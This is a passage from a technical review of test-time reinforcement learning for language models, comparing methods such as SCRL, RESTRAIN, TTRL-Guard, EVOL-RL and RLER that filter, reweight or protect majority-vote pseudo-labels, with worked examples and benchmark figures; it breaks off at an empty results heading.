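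AIME 2025 has only thirty problems, so 8.4% means that the model solved about two and a half of them per attempt, and 3.9% means a little over one. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives a steadier comparison on the same test, scoring 19.0% with TTRL and 22.8% with SCRL when both sampled 64 rollouts. That gain disappeared when Yan and colleagues lowered the share threshold to 0.25 (19.0%), halved the margin threshold (18.8%), or changed the weight of the entropy term from 0.1 to either 0 or 0.2 (19.0% both times). They report the AMC score for a single configuration as 67.5% in one comparison and 68.5% in another, so differences of about a point mean little, but these drops are larger than that.

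Yan and colleagues used the same thresholds for every model and test, and SCRL still outscored TTRL in most cases, especially on hard questions and with few rollouts, though not on Minerva with the 3B model. But a developer without an answer key could not tell whether 0.0625 was the wrong margin for a new set of questions.

### Reweighting the vote

A weak vote could also be a sign that counting votes is too crude. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give every rollout a vote in proportion to the model's confidence, in a method called SCOPE. At each position they take the k most probable next tokens and compute

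C = −(1/k) · Σ log P(j)

where P(j) is the probability of the j-th of those tokens. If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very little, their logarithms are large negative numbers, and C is high. SCOPE splits a rollout into steps wherever there is a blank line, averages C within each step, and then averages over the steps. A short step therefore counts as much as a long one, so a long run of routine text can't hide a brief moment of doubt.

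In the group of sixteen, A has six votes and the correct answer, B, has five, so B would overtake A if the model were, on average, more than 1.2 times as confident in its B rollouts. If the model were equally confident in both, A would receive the full reward, because SCOPE never abstains.

SCOPE softens the effect of close votes by dividing the rollouts into subgroups and giving each its own pseudo-label, instead of using one for the whole group. To choose each label, it draws a random sample from the full group and holds a confidence-weighted vote on that sample. When one answer is far ahead, every subgroup gets the same label. If answers A and B were nearly tied, A would win some of the votes and B others, so some of the B rollouts would earn a reward. SCOPE chooses the subgroup size separately for each question, balancing how many rollouts match their label against how many different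 labels the subgroups produce.

SCOPE raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four mathematics tests from 58.2% with TTRL to 62.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 26.4% to 28.2%. Most of the benefit seems to depend on the subgroups. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 47.1% with TTRL and 52.7% with SCOPE, but only 47.9% with the confidence weighting alone and 47.7% with the subgroups alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the subgroups alone raised the score from 16.5% to 20.4%, while the confidence weighting alone raised it to 16.7%.

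This is odd, because the weighting did improve the labels. During training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 25.4% of TTRL's pseudo-labels were correct. SCOPE reached 29.6% when the whole group shared a label and 30.7% when it set the subgroup size automatically. Correcting four labels in every hundred evidently did little for the model while about 70 remained wrong. Spreading the reward over several candidate answers helped more, and that is closer to abstaining than to choosing a better single answer. The extra computation was roughly 10%.

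### Discarding contested questions

In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) drop the whole question when the vote on its answer is close. In their self-play system, DiagEvo, one model, the challenger, writes mathematics problems and another, the solver, learns to answer them. A third model records the causes of the solver's failures so that the challenger can write new problems that target those causes.

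The solver answers each new problem twelve times. DiagEvo keeps the problem only if the leading answer has between 25% and 75% of the votes and at least 1.6 times as many as the runner-up. The upper limit removes problems too easy for the solver to learn much from. The group of sixteen passes the limits on vote share but fails the ratio test, since six votes are only 1.2 times five, so DiagEvo would discard the problem without penalizing answers D and E.

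DiagEvo's ratio test treats weak votes differently from SCRL's fixed thresholds. Suppose the leading answer has three votes out of twelve and every other answer has one. The ratio of the top two vote counts is 3, so DiagEvo accepts the label, but SCRL would reject it because the vote share is only 0.25. DiagEvo's test filters out answers with a strong rival more than answers with a low vote share.

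For Qwen3-8B-Base, adding the ratio test to the limits on vote share raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 points, to 72.3%. After five rounds of training, the solver's majority vote was right on 75% of 200 generated problems with answers that people had checked, compared with 72% without the ratio test. Both gains are modest, and changing the required ratio moved average benchmark accuracy by up to a point. Wei and colleagues also relied on 600 labelled questions to tune the settings and choose the checkpoint from each run.

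Discarding a question does less harm here than in test-time training, because the challenger can always generate another. TTRL has a fixed set of questions, and those the filter rejects are likely to be the ones the model most needs to improve on. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that a mistake shared by most of the solver's responses will pass both tests.

### Changing the samples

After studying weak votes, Xu and colleagues developed Hi-TTRL, a method that samples more rollouts when agreement is too low or too high. It first generates half of the group and trains on that half if the leading answer's vote share is between 0.25 and 0.75. Otherwise, it generates the other half from hints, which are opening passages of reasoning that the policy itself has written, and takes the vote over all the rollouts.

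Low agreement calls for a hint that the model considers very probable. Hi-TTRL draws hints from a distribution in which the probability of a passage is proportional to its probability under the policy raised to the power α. With α = 4, likely passages become much more dominant. The sampler builds the hint in blocks of 128 tokens, and after adding each block it tries ten revisions. In each, it picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

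min(1, (P_new / P_old)^(α − 1))

where P_new and P_old are the policy's probabilities for the two versions. With α = 4, a version that is twice as probable always replaces the old one, and a version half as probable does so one time in eight. All the remaining rollouts then continue from a single hint of up to 512 tokens, which tends to bring their answers together. When agreement is too high, α = 0.25 favours less likely passages, and four shorter hints lead the rollouts in different directions.

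Hi-TTRL had higher average single-response accuracy than TTRL across five mathematics benchmarks, with 49.7% versus 42.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 43.3% versus 40.6% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and 54.4% versus 52.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base. About half of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the largest of the three, comes from Minerva, where Hi-TTRL scored 36.0% and TTRL 17.1%.

A further experiment on AMC raises doubts about how much weak votes matter. When Xu and colleagues used hints only for low agreement, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 45.0%, compared with 44.9% for TTRL, and Qwen3-4B-Base scored 47.6%, compared with 48.2% for TTRL. Using hints only for high agreement raised the 4B model to 53.7%, close to the full method's 54.5%. Most of the larger model's benefit therefore came from restoring variety to questions where its sampled answers already agreed. The smaller model improved only with both kinds of hint,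 reaching 48.1%.

Producing agreement by design also makes a vote less informative. A vote is informative because separate attempts at a question have converged on one answer, and rollouts that share their first 512 tokens are no longer separate attempts. If the hint contains a mistake, most of them will probably repeat it. Xu and colleagues found that hints often changed the winning answer on low-agreement questions and that average accuracy on those questions rose, so in their tests the hints helped more often than they misled. They also tried a cruder way of adjusting agreement, lowering the sampling temperature for weak votes and raising it for strong ones, which worked less well. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 23.7% on Minerva, against 30.6% for TTRL and 32.7% for Hi-TTRL.

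One weakness of Hi-TTRL is that its rule does not account for the runner-up. If the group of sixteen rollouts were the first half of a larger group, A's vote share of 0.375 would fall inside the accepted range. Hi-TTRL would then add no hints, and A would receive its full advantage of +1.29.

### Earlier filters in preference training

In 2024, before TTRL, researchers were already withholding training signals when agreement was weak, in methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses per problem from Llama 3 8B. They trained the model to prefer a response with the most frequent answer over one with the least frequent answer. On mathematics problems, they kept a pair only if the most frequent answer had at least half of the votes.

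They also multiplied the loss for each pair by the difference in vote share between its two answers. In the group of sixteen, A has less than half the votes, so the method would drop the question. With a lower threshold, it would pair A with D or E, at a weight of 5/16. B, the correct answer, would not appear in the pair and so would avoid a direct penalty, as it does under SCRL. The weighting also works as intended, because direct preference optimisation does not divide by a group's standard deviation, which would cancel the factor.

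After two rounds, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.2% to 63.9%, close to the 64.3% that a similar method achieved with the correct answers. Fine-tuning on the majority rollouts alone, as in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, reached 56.7%, so learning what to avoid added about seven points. For the second round, Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold from 50% of the votes to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on the harder MATH problems, because training had made the model more consistent. SCRL keeps its thresholds fixed, so they become easier to pass as training goes on, whether or not the answers improve.

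For open-ended instructions, where voting does not work, Wang, He and colleagues (*CREAM*, 2024) looked for disagreement between successive versions of the model. They argue that self-rewarding training goes wrong because it forces the model to choose a winner even when two responses are about equally good, and then treats that arbitrary choice as certain. CREAM scores each response by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under a reference model. It ranks the responses with both the current and previous versions of the model, and measures how well the two rankings agree.

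If C is the consistency between the current and previous models' rankings, CREAM's training loss gives weight C to the preferred order and 1 − C to the reverse. When C is 1, this is ordinary preference training. When C is 0.5, the two orders have equal weight, and the loss is lowest if the model has no preference between the responses. CREAM therefore weakens the training preference gradually as consistency falls towards 0.5, whereas a vote threshold either keeps an example or discards it. However, the current model has learned from the previous one's rankings, so the two may agree because they have the same bias.

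Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, filtered a separate reward model's labels by confidence. They trained the model on 15% of a set of human ratings, had it label pairs of answers from the rest, and retrained it on its high-confidence labels. At first they kept pairs in which the model gave one answer more than a 55% chance of being good and the other less than 45%. Once these easy pairs stopped helping, they switched to pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.3.

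On a well-known set of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama 3 8B rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for one trained on all the human ratings. The first round of self-labelling improved accuracy the most, by about 4.5 points on average across models and datasets. The second added little, and in one case accuracy fell. Huang and colleagues prove that the process converges to a better reward model, but the proof assumes that both the initial model and the labels it is confident about are right more than half the time. The human ratings help to meet that condition at the start, but a policy that trains on its own votes has no such help. On questions where it confidently prefers a wrong answer, the filter will keep the wrong label.

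## The case for protecting minority answers

A filter based on agreement can reject a weak majority, but it does little to protect a correct answer with fewer votes. In the group of sixteen, the majority vote penalises the correct answer, B, and after enough such updates the model may stop producing it at all. A rule that chooses among sampled answers cannot recover one that the model no longer samples. Some researchers therefore want selection to preserve less common answers while it is still unclear which answer is right.

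### Giving every answer some weight

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, treat every answer in the group as a possible label, because the correct answer often appears somewhere in the sample when the majority vote misses it. If answer j has a vote share of f_j, its weight is

w_j = g(f_j) / Σ_l g(f_l)

where g is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve that gives frequent answers more weight than rare ones. The curve's width, σ, controls how much more. With σ near zero, the leading answer gets all the weight, as in TTRL, and with a very large σ all answers get the same weight. Yu and colleagues use σ = 0.5. For each answer in turn, they compute the GRPO loss as if that answer were correct, and then add up the losses in proportion to the weights.

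The table shows each rollout's total advantage across the five possible labels in the group of sixteen, assuming the curve peaks at a vote share of 1.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority vote | RESTRAIN's weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 6 | +1.29 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| B (correct) | 5 | −0.77 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| C (wrong) | 3 | −0.77 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| D (wrong) | 1 | −0.77 | −0.08 | +0.34 |
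| E (wrong) | 1 | −0.77 | −0.08 | +0.34 |

RESTRAIN's weights almost cancel the update on this question. A still gains slightly, but B loses nothing. Equal weights would be much worse, because GRPO amplifies rewards for rare answers, so D and E would gain the most. This probably explains why, in Yu and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed even sooner with equal weights than with the majority answer alone.

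RESTRAIN also shrinks the update on questions with a fragile vote. It multiplies the loss for each question by

u = g(f_ref)

where f_ref is the leading answer's vote share when the untrained model attempts the question. If the untrained model had split its votes as in the group of sixteen, u would be about 0.46, compared with 1 for a unanimous vote. Yu and colleagues compute these weights once, before training, so that the model cannot earn larger updates by becoming more confident. When they recomputed the weights during training instead, accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps.

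### Penalising the whole group

When the leading answer has fewer than κ votes, RESTRAIN sets every reward to 0 instead of trying to identify a correct answer. This makes every advantage 0, and RESTRAIN then subtracts a penalty δ from each one. Yu and colleagues got their best results with κ = 3 and δ = 1, sampling 16 rollouts per question. With these settings, every rollout gets an advantage of −1 if no answer has more than two votes. The group of sixteen is not penalized because A has six votes.

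This rule is strange for a method meant to protect minority answers, because a correct answer with two votes gets the same penalty as the wrong answers around it. Yu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that groups with answers this scattered rarely contain a correct one.

RESTRAIN's penalty also makes it hard to accept Yan and colleagues' claim that SCRL's negative labels are the first negative supervision in test-time reinforcement learning. RESTRAIN appeared five months before SCRL, and Yu and colleagues had tested it on unlabelled test questions. Yan and colleagues themselves cite it as a method that penalises low-confidence responses.

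SCRL penalises only rare answers with high entropy. Because its penalty changes the rewards, it also raises the advantages of the other rollouts. RESTRAIN instead subtracts its penalty after GRPO has compared the rewards, which makes every sampled response less likely and shifts probability towards responses the model did not sample. SCRL's penalty is therefore new in being targeted, but the results don't clearly show that it works better. On Llama 3.1 8B, SCRL averaged 29.0% across AIME 2024 and AMC and RESTRAIN averaged 28.4%, with SCRL ahead on AIME and RESTRAIN on AMC.

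### RESTRAIN's results

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 math problems without their answers. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 38.0% to 51.0%. TTRL reached 42.2%, and GRPO with the answer key reached 51.4%.

RESTRAIN's near tie with training on the answer key depends on one benchmark, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. RESTRAIN scored 80.9% on it, and training with the answer key scored 73.7%. On the other five benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 44.9%, training with the answer key 46.9% and TTRL 38.7%. MMLU scores may also partly depend on whether a model gives its answer in a usable form. OctoThinker, a model derived from Llama that Yu and colleagues also trained, started at 8.6% on this test, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Across all six benchmarks, RESTRAIN also beat TTRL on OctoThinker, 35.8% to 30.6%,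 but fell short of the 39.6% reached by training with the answer key.

The gains also depend on precise settings. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy when Yu and colleagues changed one setting and kept the others fixed.

| Setting | Lower value | Chosen value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the weighting curve, σ | 42.2 (σ = 0.25) | 51.0 (σ = 0.5) | 37.0 (σ = 1) |
| Size of the penalty, δ | 44.0 (δ = 0.1) | 51.0 (δ = 1) | 39.1 (δ = 2) |
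| Votes needed to avoid the penalty, κ | 42.5 (κ = 2) | 51.0 (κ = 3) | 43.0 (κ = 5) |

Every change lowered the score by at least seven points, and most left the model close to or below TTRL's 42.2%. Doubling σ left the model worse than it was before training. A developer without an answer key would have no obvious way to find the settings that work.

Another comparison separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of dropping unreliable questions. With δ = 0, RESTRAIN gives scattered groups neither reward nor penalty, which amounts to discarding them. The model then averaged 41.7%, compared with 42.1% when Yu and colleagues trained on those groups with the soft weights. Discarding the questions made almost no difference, whereas penalising them added about nine points. SCRL also needed its negative labels to beat TTRL, so both methods suggest that abstention alone achieves little.

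### Tracking individual problems

An average can rise while a model forgets how to solve particular problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this by following each problem through TTRL training, using three models and problems from AIME 2025 and MATH500. They compared the share of correct responses at the start and end of training, and sorted the problems by how that share changed:

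- 44.5% were already solvable, with at least 70% of responses correct at the start and at least 60% at the end.
- 0.7% were learned, rising from under 15% correct to at least 50%.
- 21.6% degraded, starting with at least 50% correct and losing more than 20 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues conclude that TTRL makes a model worse at 31 times as many problems as it teaches the model to solve. But their categories exaggerate the imbalance. A problem that goes from 20% correct to 100% does not count as learned, because it started above 15%. A problem that falls from 100% to 75% counts as degraded, even though the vote would still pick the correct answer.

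The damage also depends heavily on the model. On MATH500, 53.8% of problems degraded for Llama 3.2 3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Lin and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's low rate to its high starting accuracy, since it already solved about three quarters of the problems reliably.

These losses do not quite support the idea that the correct answer starts as a minority. A problem counts as degraded only if at least half of the responses were correct at first, so the correct answer usually had the most votes. Lin and colleagues suggest that updates on hard problems worsen the model's performance on easier ones. A rule that acts only on weak votes would miss the start of such a decline.

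### The period before a wrong answer takes over

The correct answer disappears gradually during training. Lin and colleagues examined the MATH500 problems that Llama 3.2 3B could no longer solve by the end of training or had never been able to solve. The correct answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time at first, but almost never by the final third of training. Problems that degraded rarely recovered. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win the vote, the correct-answer extinction window.

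To detect this window without an answer key, they use the flip rate, which measures how often a question's pseudo-label changes. Over the last W votes on a question it is

flip rate = (number of times the winning answer changed) / W

with W = 5. If the winners of six successive votes were A, B, A, A, B and B, the label changed three times in five and the flip rate is 0.6. For the Llama model, correct answers made up 41.1% of the samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had fallen. But a low flip rate does not identify a wrong label, because the vote also stops changing when it settles on the correct answer.

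Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes to training. The first reduces the weight of questions whose label keeps changing, multiplying it by 1 − 0.5 × flip rate, so a flip rate of 0.6 reduces the weight to 0.7. The weight falls by a further 30% if the flip rate is above 0.3 and the leading answer has more than 60% of the current vote. Lin and colleagues introduce the factor as a multiplier on the reward, which GRPO's normalisation would cancel, but their final formula applies it to the question's whole loss, where it does have an effect.

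TTRL-Guard then gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, provided the flip rate is above 0.3. In the group of sixteen an answer needs four votes, so the method protects B, which has five, but not C, which has three. It computes a separate loss that rewards only the protected answers, and mixes it with the majority-vote loss:

loss = (1 − β) × majority loss + β × minority loss

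The weight β grows with the flip rate, up to 0.3. If GRPO normalises both losses in the usual way, then at β = 0.3 B's advantage rises from −0.77 to −0.10 and A's falls from +1.29 to +0.70. Even at this maximum, the update still reinforces A and slightly penalises B. The protection slows B's decline, which gives B more chance of winning a later vote.

The last change applies to questions where the vote has settled after a period of competition. If a question's flip rate was once above 0.3 and its leading answer has since averaged more than half of the votes, TTRL-Guard skips the update with a probability of 70%. It still records the votes, and it skips at most a quarter of the questions at any step. This limits further reinforcement of wrong answers, but the method also skips questions that have settled on the correct answer.

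On MATH500, Llama 3.2 3B got worse on 60.2% of problems with TTRL and 28.0% with TTRL-Guard. These figures include smaller declines as well as the degraded problems. With TTRL-Guard, the model solved 32.0% of problems reliably throughout, up from 2.8% with TTRL, but it learned to solve only four of the 500, up from one. TTRL-Guard therefore mostly preserved answers that the model already preferred and rescued very few that had started as small minorities.

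The effect on accuracy was less impressive. On Llama 3.2 3B, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 24.1% with TTRL, 29.2% with TTRL-Guard and 29.6% with SCOPE, which weights votes by confidence. TTRL-Guard did better on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 45.5% compared with 42.3% for TTRL and 42.0% for SCOPE, although two thirds of its gain over TTRL came from the thirty problems of AIME 2025. On Qwen3-4B, TTRL-Guard and SCOPE were nearly level, at 59.7% and 59.5% respectively. Lin and colleagues attribute SCOPE's score on Llama to better results on problems the model could already solve, but many users would want that improvement.

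The accuracy and tracking figures are also hard to reconcile. By the end of TTRL training on MATH500, 60.2% of problems had got worse for Llama 3.2 3B, losing 63 percentage points on average, and another 36.4% had stayed almost entirely wrong. Final accuracy should therefore be no more than about a third, yet Lin and colleagues report 52.1%, up from 43.9% before training. The reported score may come from an earlier checkpoint, in which case it was measured before the damage and the average did not hide it.

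### Rewarding unusual reasoning

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, protect variety in the reasoning instead of choosing which minority answers to reward. Their method, EVOL-RL, converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, called an embedding, and uses the embeddings to measure how similar the responses are. The novelty of a response is

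u = 1 − (s + m)/2

where s is its average similarity to the other responses on its side of the vote, majority or minority, and m is its similarity to the closest match anywhere in the group. EVOL-RL rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1 on each side of the vote. A response that agrees with the majority earns between 0.5 and 1, depending on its novelty, and one that disagrees earns between −1 and −0.5.

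A minority response can therefore never receive a higher reward than a majority one. In the group of sixteen, B's rollouts would all have negative advantages, however novel, because the group's mean reward could not fall below −0.375. To keep the model's responses varied, EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for high entropy and raises GRPO's upper clipping limit, so that the probability of a rare but well-rewarded response can rise further in one step.

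Zhou and colleagues tested whether EVOL-RL preserves correct minority answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500 and examined problems where the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, the share of these problems with at least one correct response fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL, but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. The set of problems with a wrong majority changes during training, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, this is more direct evidence for protecting minority answers than a rise in average accuracy would be.

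The two methods differed most in pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct. After training on AIME 2024 with TTRL, Qwen3-4B-Base had a single-response accuracy and a pass@16 of 16.7% on those problems, because it solved five of the thirty every time and never solved the others. With EVOL-RL, its single-response accuracy was 20.6% and its pass@16 was 40.9%. On AIME 2025, which neither method had trained on, single-response accuracy was 4.6% with TTRL and 17.1% with EVOL-RL.

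It is unclear how much of EVOL-RL's advantage over TTRL comes from rewarding novelty. In the runs on AIME 2024, removing the novelty reward but keeping the entropy bonus and looser clipping lowered pass@16 only from 40.9% to 35.6%, still far above TTRL. Removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 31.4%, and single-response accuracy fell to the untrained model's 10.0%. Novelty mattered more when the model trained on MATH500, where removing it cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. Adding all three parts to ordinary GRPO with an answer key also raised single-response accuracy on AIME 2024 by 8.5 points. So part of EVOL-RL's advantage probably comes from better exploration in general, which would help even when the majority is right.

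### Questions with several correct answers

When a question has many correct answers, a majority vote that picks one of them still penalises the others. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks of this kind. In one, the model sees the top view of a structure of blocks and must propose a three-dimensional arrangement that matches it. In another, it must propose a diagram of causes and effects that fits a set of experimental results. The paper measures the recovery rate, the share of a problem's valid answers that the model finds within a fixed number of attempts.

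TTRL did badly by this measure even when nearly every response was valid. On the block task, Qwen3-8B reached 99.9% accuracy but recovered only 9.1% of the valid answers, because it had learned to give the same answer almost every time. Vote counts are the wrong basis for choosing answers here, because a rare answer may be either an error or a valid alternative that the model has not yet learned to produce often, and both get few votes.

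MS-TTRL uses a different signal for correctness. The model checks each distinct answer eight times by working backwards from it to see whether it fits the problem. An answer that passes at least 87.5% of the checks counts as correct, and one that passes 50% or fewer counts as wrong and earns nothing. Answers in between earn their pass rate as a reward, and the model checks them again the next time the problem comes up. For an answer that counts as correct and appears n times in a group of G rollouts, the reward is

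0.9 + 0.1 × G/n

With eight rollouts, an accepted answer receives a reward of 1.7 if it appears once and 1.1 if it appears four times. Frequency affects only the size of an accepted answer's reward.

MS-TTRL raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate on the block task to 57.1%, slightly above the 54.5% that a similar method achieved with true labels. Across four tasks and three models, MS-TTRL's recovery rate averaged 19 points higher than that of the best vote-based method.

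### When protection preserves errors

A rule that relies only on votes cannot distinguish a correct minority from a wrong one. If A were correct in the group of sixteen and B wrong, TTRL-Guard would give B the same relief and take the same amount from A. Across many questions, the leading answer is more likely to be correct than the runner-up, so protection will often help a wrong answer. Protection can still help training if it delays a premature decision and later votes are more accurate. But if the votes do not improve, it only slows learning on questions that the majority had right.

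Protecting minority answers can greatly reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues modified TTRL to reward the two most frequent answers instead of one. On the causal task, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 99.97% to 18.95% and its recovery rate fell from 36.9% to 19.3%, so the model lost valid answers as well as producing more invalid ones. On a third task, which asks for logical expressions, recovery rose by about four points but accuracy fell by 16. This was a harsher test than TTRL-Guard's small minority reward because it also gave the rarer of the two answers the larger reward. RESTRAIN's collapse with equal weights probably has a similar cause.

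Smaller amounts of protection can also be excessive. When Lin and colleagues raised the maximum weight on minority answers above 0.3, both accuracy and the ratio of learned to degraded problems fell. They attribute this to wrong answers that had a quarter of the votes. They expect TTRL-Guard to work best when 30% to 70% of the model's initial responses are correct. There may be no correct minority to protect below that range, and few correct answers need protection above it. Hard questions, where majorities are least reliable, therefore often have the fewest correct answers to protect.

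Checking the answers reduces the problem, but only as far as the checks are accurate. When Zhang and colleagues gave larger rewards to all rare answers that had earned some reward, instead of only those that had passed nearly every check, accuracy on the causal task fell from 93.75% to 59.59%. MS-TTRL did best on tasks whose answers are relatively easy to check, since comparing a diagram with a few experimental results is easier than finding every diagram that fits. On a set of mathematics problems with several correct answers each, MS-TTRL found more of the correct answers than TTRL did, but fewer than the model had found before training.

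Other methods train the model to check answers, using the answers that win its own votes as examples of correct ones. *TRUER* (2026) points out that such checks still depend on the model's consensus. MS-TTRL's checks don't use the vote, but they still rely on the model to judge its own answers.

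## The case for scoring with more than one model

The rules described so far all use the answers and judgements of a single model. Tan and colleagues argue that confident mistakes then reinforce themselves, because the policy's own confidence decides its reward. They therefore have other models share in the scoring, hoping that those models make different mistakes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* supports using information from outside the policy, arguing that a model's own votes generally can't reveal that its most likely answer is wrong.

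### Three measures of reward bias

Tan and colleagues measure the problem in three ways. Reward noise is the average distance between the reward a rollout received, r_i, and the reward an answer key would have given it, r*_i:

noise = (1/G) · Σ |r_i − r*_i|

In the group of sixteen, eleven of the majority vote's rewards (six for A and five for B) are off by 1. The frequency reward, which equals the answer's vote share, makes those errors smaller but adds slight ones for C, D and E. The sums are

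majority vote: (6 × 1 + 5 × 1) / 16 = 11/16 ≈ 0.69

frequency reward: (6 × 0.375 + 5 × 0.6875 + 3 × 0.1875 + 2 × 0.0625) / 16 = 6.375/16 ≈ 0.40

Policy–reward coupling measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own opinion. Let r̃_i be the reward that rollout i would receive if only the policy that wrote it had a vote. Then

coupling = 1 − (1/G) · Σ |r_i − r̃_i|

A policy that scores itself has a coupling of 1 by definition. Scoring the group of sixteen with an answer key would give a coupling of 0.31 with the majority vote, but the coupling would be 1 on a question where the vote is right. Strong coupling is therefore a problem only when the majority is wrong, and Tan and colleagues report the cases where it is right and wrong separately.

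Their last measure is the skew between over-reward and under-reward. Let FP be the average amount by which rewards are too high, FN the average amount by which they are too low, and p the fraction of rollouts that are correct. If errors were equally likely on correct and wrong rollouts, FN/FP would equal p/(1 − p). The skew is the departure from that:

skew = FN/FP − p/(1 − p)

A negative value means too much over-reward. For the majority vote in the group of sixteen, the skew is 5/6 − 5/11, or about +0.38, which counts as under-reward even though more rollouts received too much than too little. Neither the vote nor the frequency reward can have a negative skew on a single question, but the sign can change when we combine questions. If we add a question that all sixteen rollouts answer correctly, the errors stay the same but 21 of the 32 rollouts are now correct, and the skew becomes 5/6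 − 21/11, or about −1.08. Tan and colleagues report a drift towards over-reward, which presumably describes many questions taken together.

### Which reward errors do the most harm

To test each measure separately, Tan and colleagues generated 375,000 arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on them. They started with correct rewards and added errors. They varied the noise by flipping rewards at random, the skew by flipping them in a chosen direction, and the coupling by tying the errors to the policy's current predictions.

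More noise in the rewards slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. At the same noise level, accuracy was higher when more of the errors were under-rewards, so rewarding a wrong answer did more harm than failing to reward a correct one. Errors that depended on the policy also did substantially more damage than the same amount of noise that did not. This coupling strengthened good updates when the majority answer was right and bad updates when it was wrong.

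In another experiment, they trained the same model on its own majority votes and used the answer key to correct some of the wrong rewards.

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6 |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6 |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4 |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1 |
| All false positives | 96.0 |
| All false negatives | 74.8 |

Correcting 30% of the false positives helped as much as correcting every false negative. This is partly because false positives are more common, since a wrong answer that wins the vote always has at least as many votes as the correct one. The controlled experiment held the total noise constant, so it is better evidence that each false positive also does more harm than each false negative.

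The 96.0% result is also relevant to abstention. Correcting every false positive changes nothing when the majority vote is right, but when the vote is wrong, it leaves every rollout with a reward of 0, so the question contributes nothing to training. This run therefore behaved like a filter that discards exactly the questions with a wrong majority. It did at least as well as training on the answer key, which reached 93.2% in a separate comparison. On these problems, a single model's votes were good enough to learn from, provided that something could pick out the wrong ones. Tan and colleagues hope that disagreement between models can help identify the wrong votes.

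### How RLER works

Reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER) uses an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs are combined. By default, it trains two copies of the same starting model. Each model writes eight rollouts per question, and RLER averages the two models' vote shares for each answer to choose one winner. Each model then trains on its own half of the questions, using the rollouts from both. Apart from random sampling, the models differ only because they train on different questions.

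The reward for a rollout mixes the majority vote with the frequency reward:

reward = α × (majority-vote reward) + (1 − α) × (frequency reward)

The mixing weight α is the winning answer's share of the pooled vote, with each policy's votes weighted by confidence. Confidence in an answer is the average token probability in the rollouts that gave that answer, rescaled relative to other answers in the same batch. The other answers therefore receive partial credit when the policies are divided, but almost none when they confidently agree.

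RLER then limits how many rollouts with each answer enter the update. The quota is G × α for the winning answer and G × (1 − p) for any other answer, where p is that answer's confidence-weighted vote share. This removes some of a weak winner's rollouts but usually keeps all the rollouts with rare answers. After training, RLER merges the two policies into one model with TIES-Merging, which combines the weights of trained networks and resolves conflicts between them. The merged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

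Suppose two policies each produced eight of the sixteen rollouts, and all the rollouts have the same confidence weight. Then α is A's plain vote share, 0.375. G could mean all sixteen rollouts or the eight from each policy, but the pseudocode sets the quota by the per-policy budget, so G is 8. A's quota is therefore 8 × 0.375, or 3. No other answer has more rollouts than its quota. If G were 16, A's quota would be 6 and the rule would discard nothing.

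| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward | Rollouts kept | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 6 | 0.61 | 3 | +1.26 |
| B (correct) | 5 | 0.20 | 5 | −0.52 |
| C (wrong) | 3 | 0.12 | 3 | −0.86 |
| D (wrong) | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | −1.20 |
| E (wrong) | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | −1.20 |

The advantages here use all sixteen rewards, because Tan and colleagues describe selecting rollouts after calculating advantages. Each A rollout gets almost the same push as under a plain majority vote (+1.29), but only half of them remain, so the total push towards A falls by about half. RLER therefore slows the move towards the wrong answer on this question but doesn't reverse it. The frequency reward alone would have given B, the correct answer, an advantage of +0.29, but mixing in even 37.5% of the majority vote makes B's advantage negative.

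Pooling can also override one policy's correct vote. Suppose B is correct, and the first policy generates five A rollouts and one each of B, C and D, while the second generates four B, two C, one A and one E. The second policy's own vote would select B, but the pooled vote selects A by six to five, so the second policy's four correct rollouts are penalized.

### RLER's results

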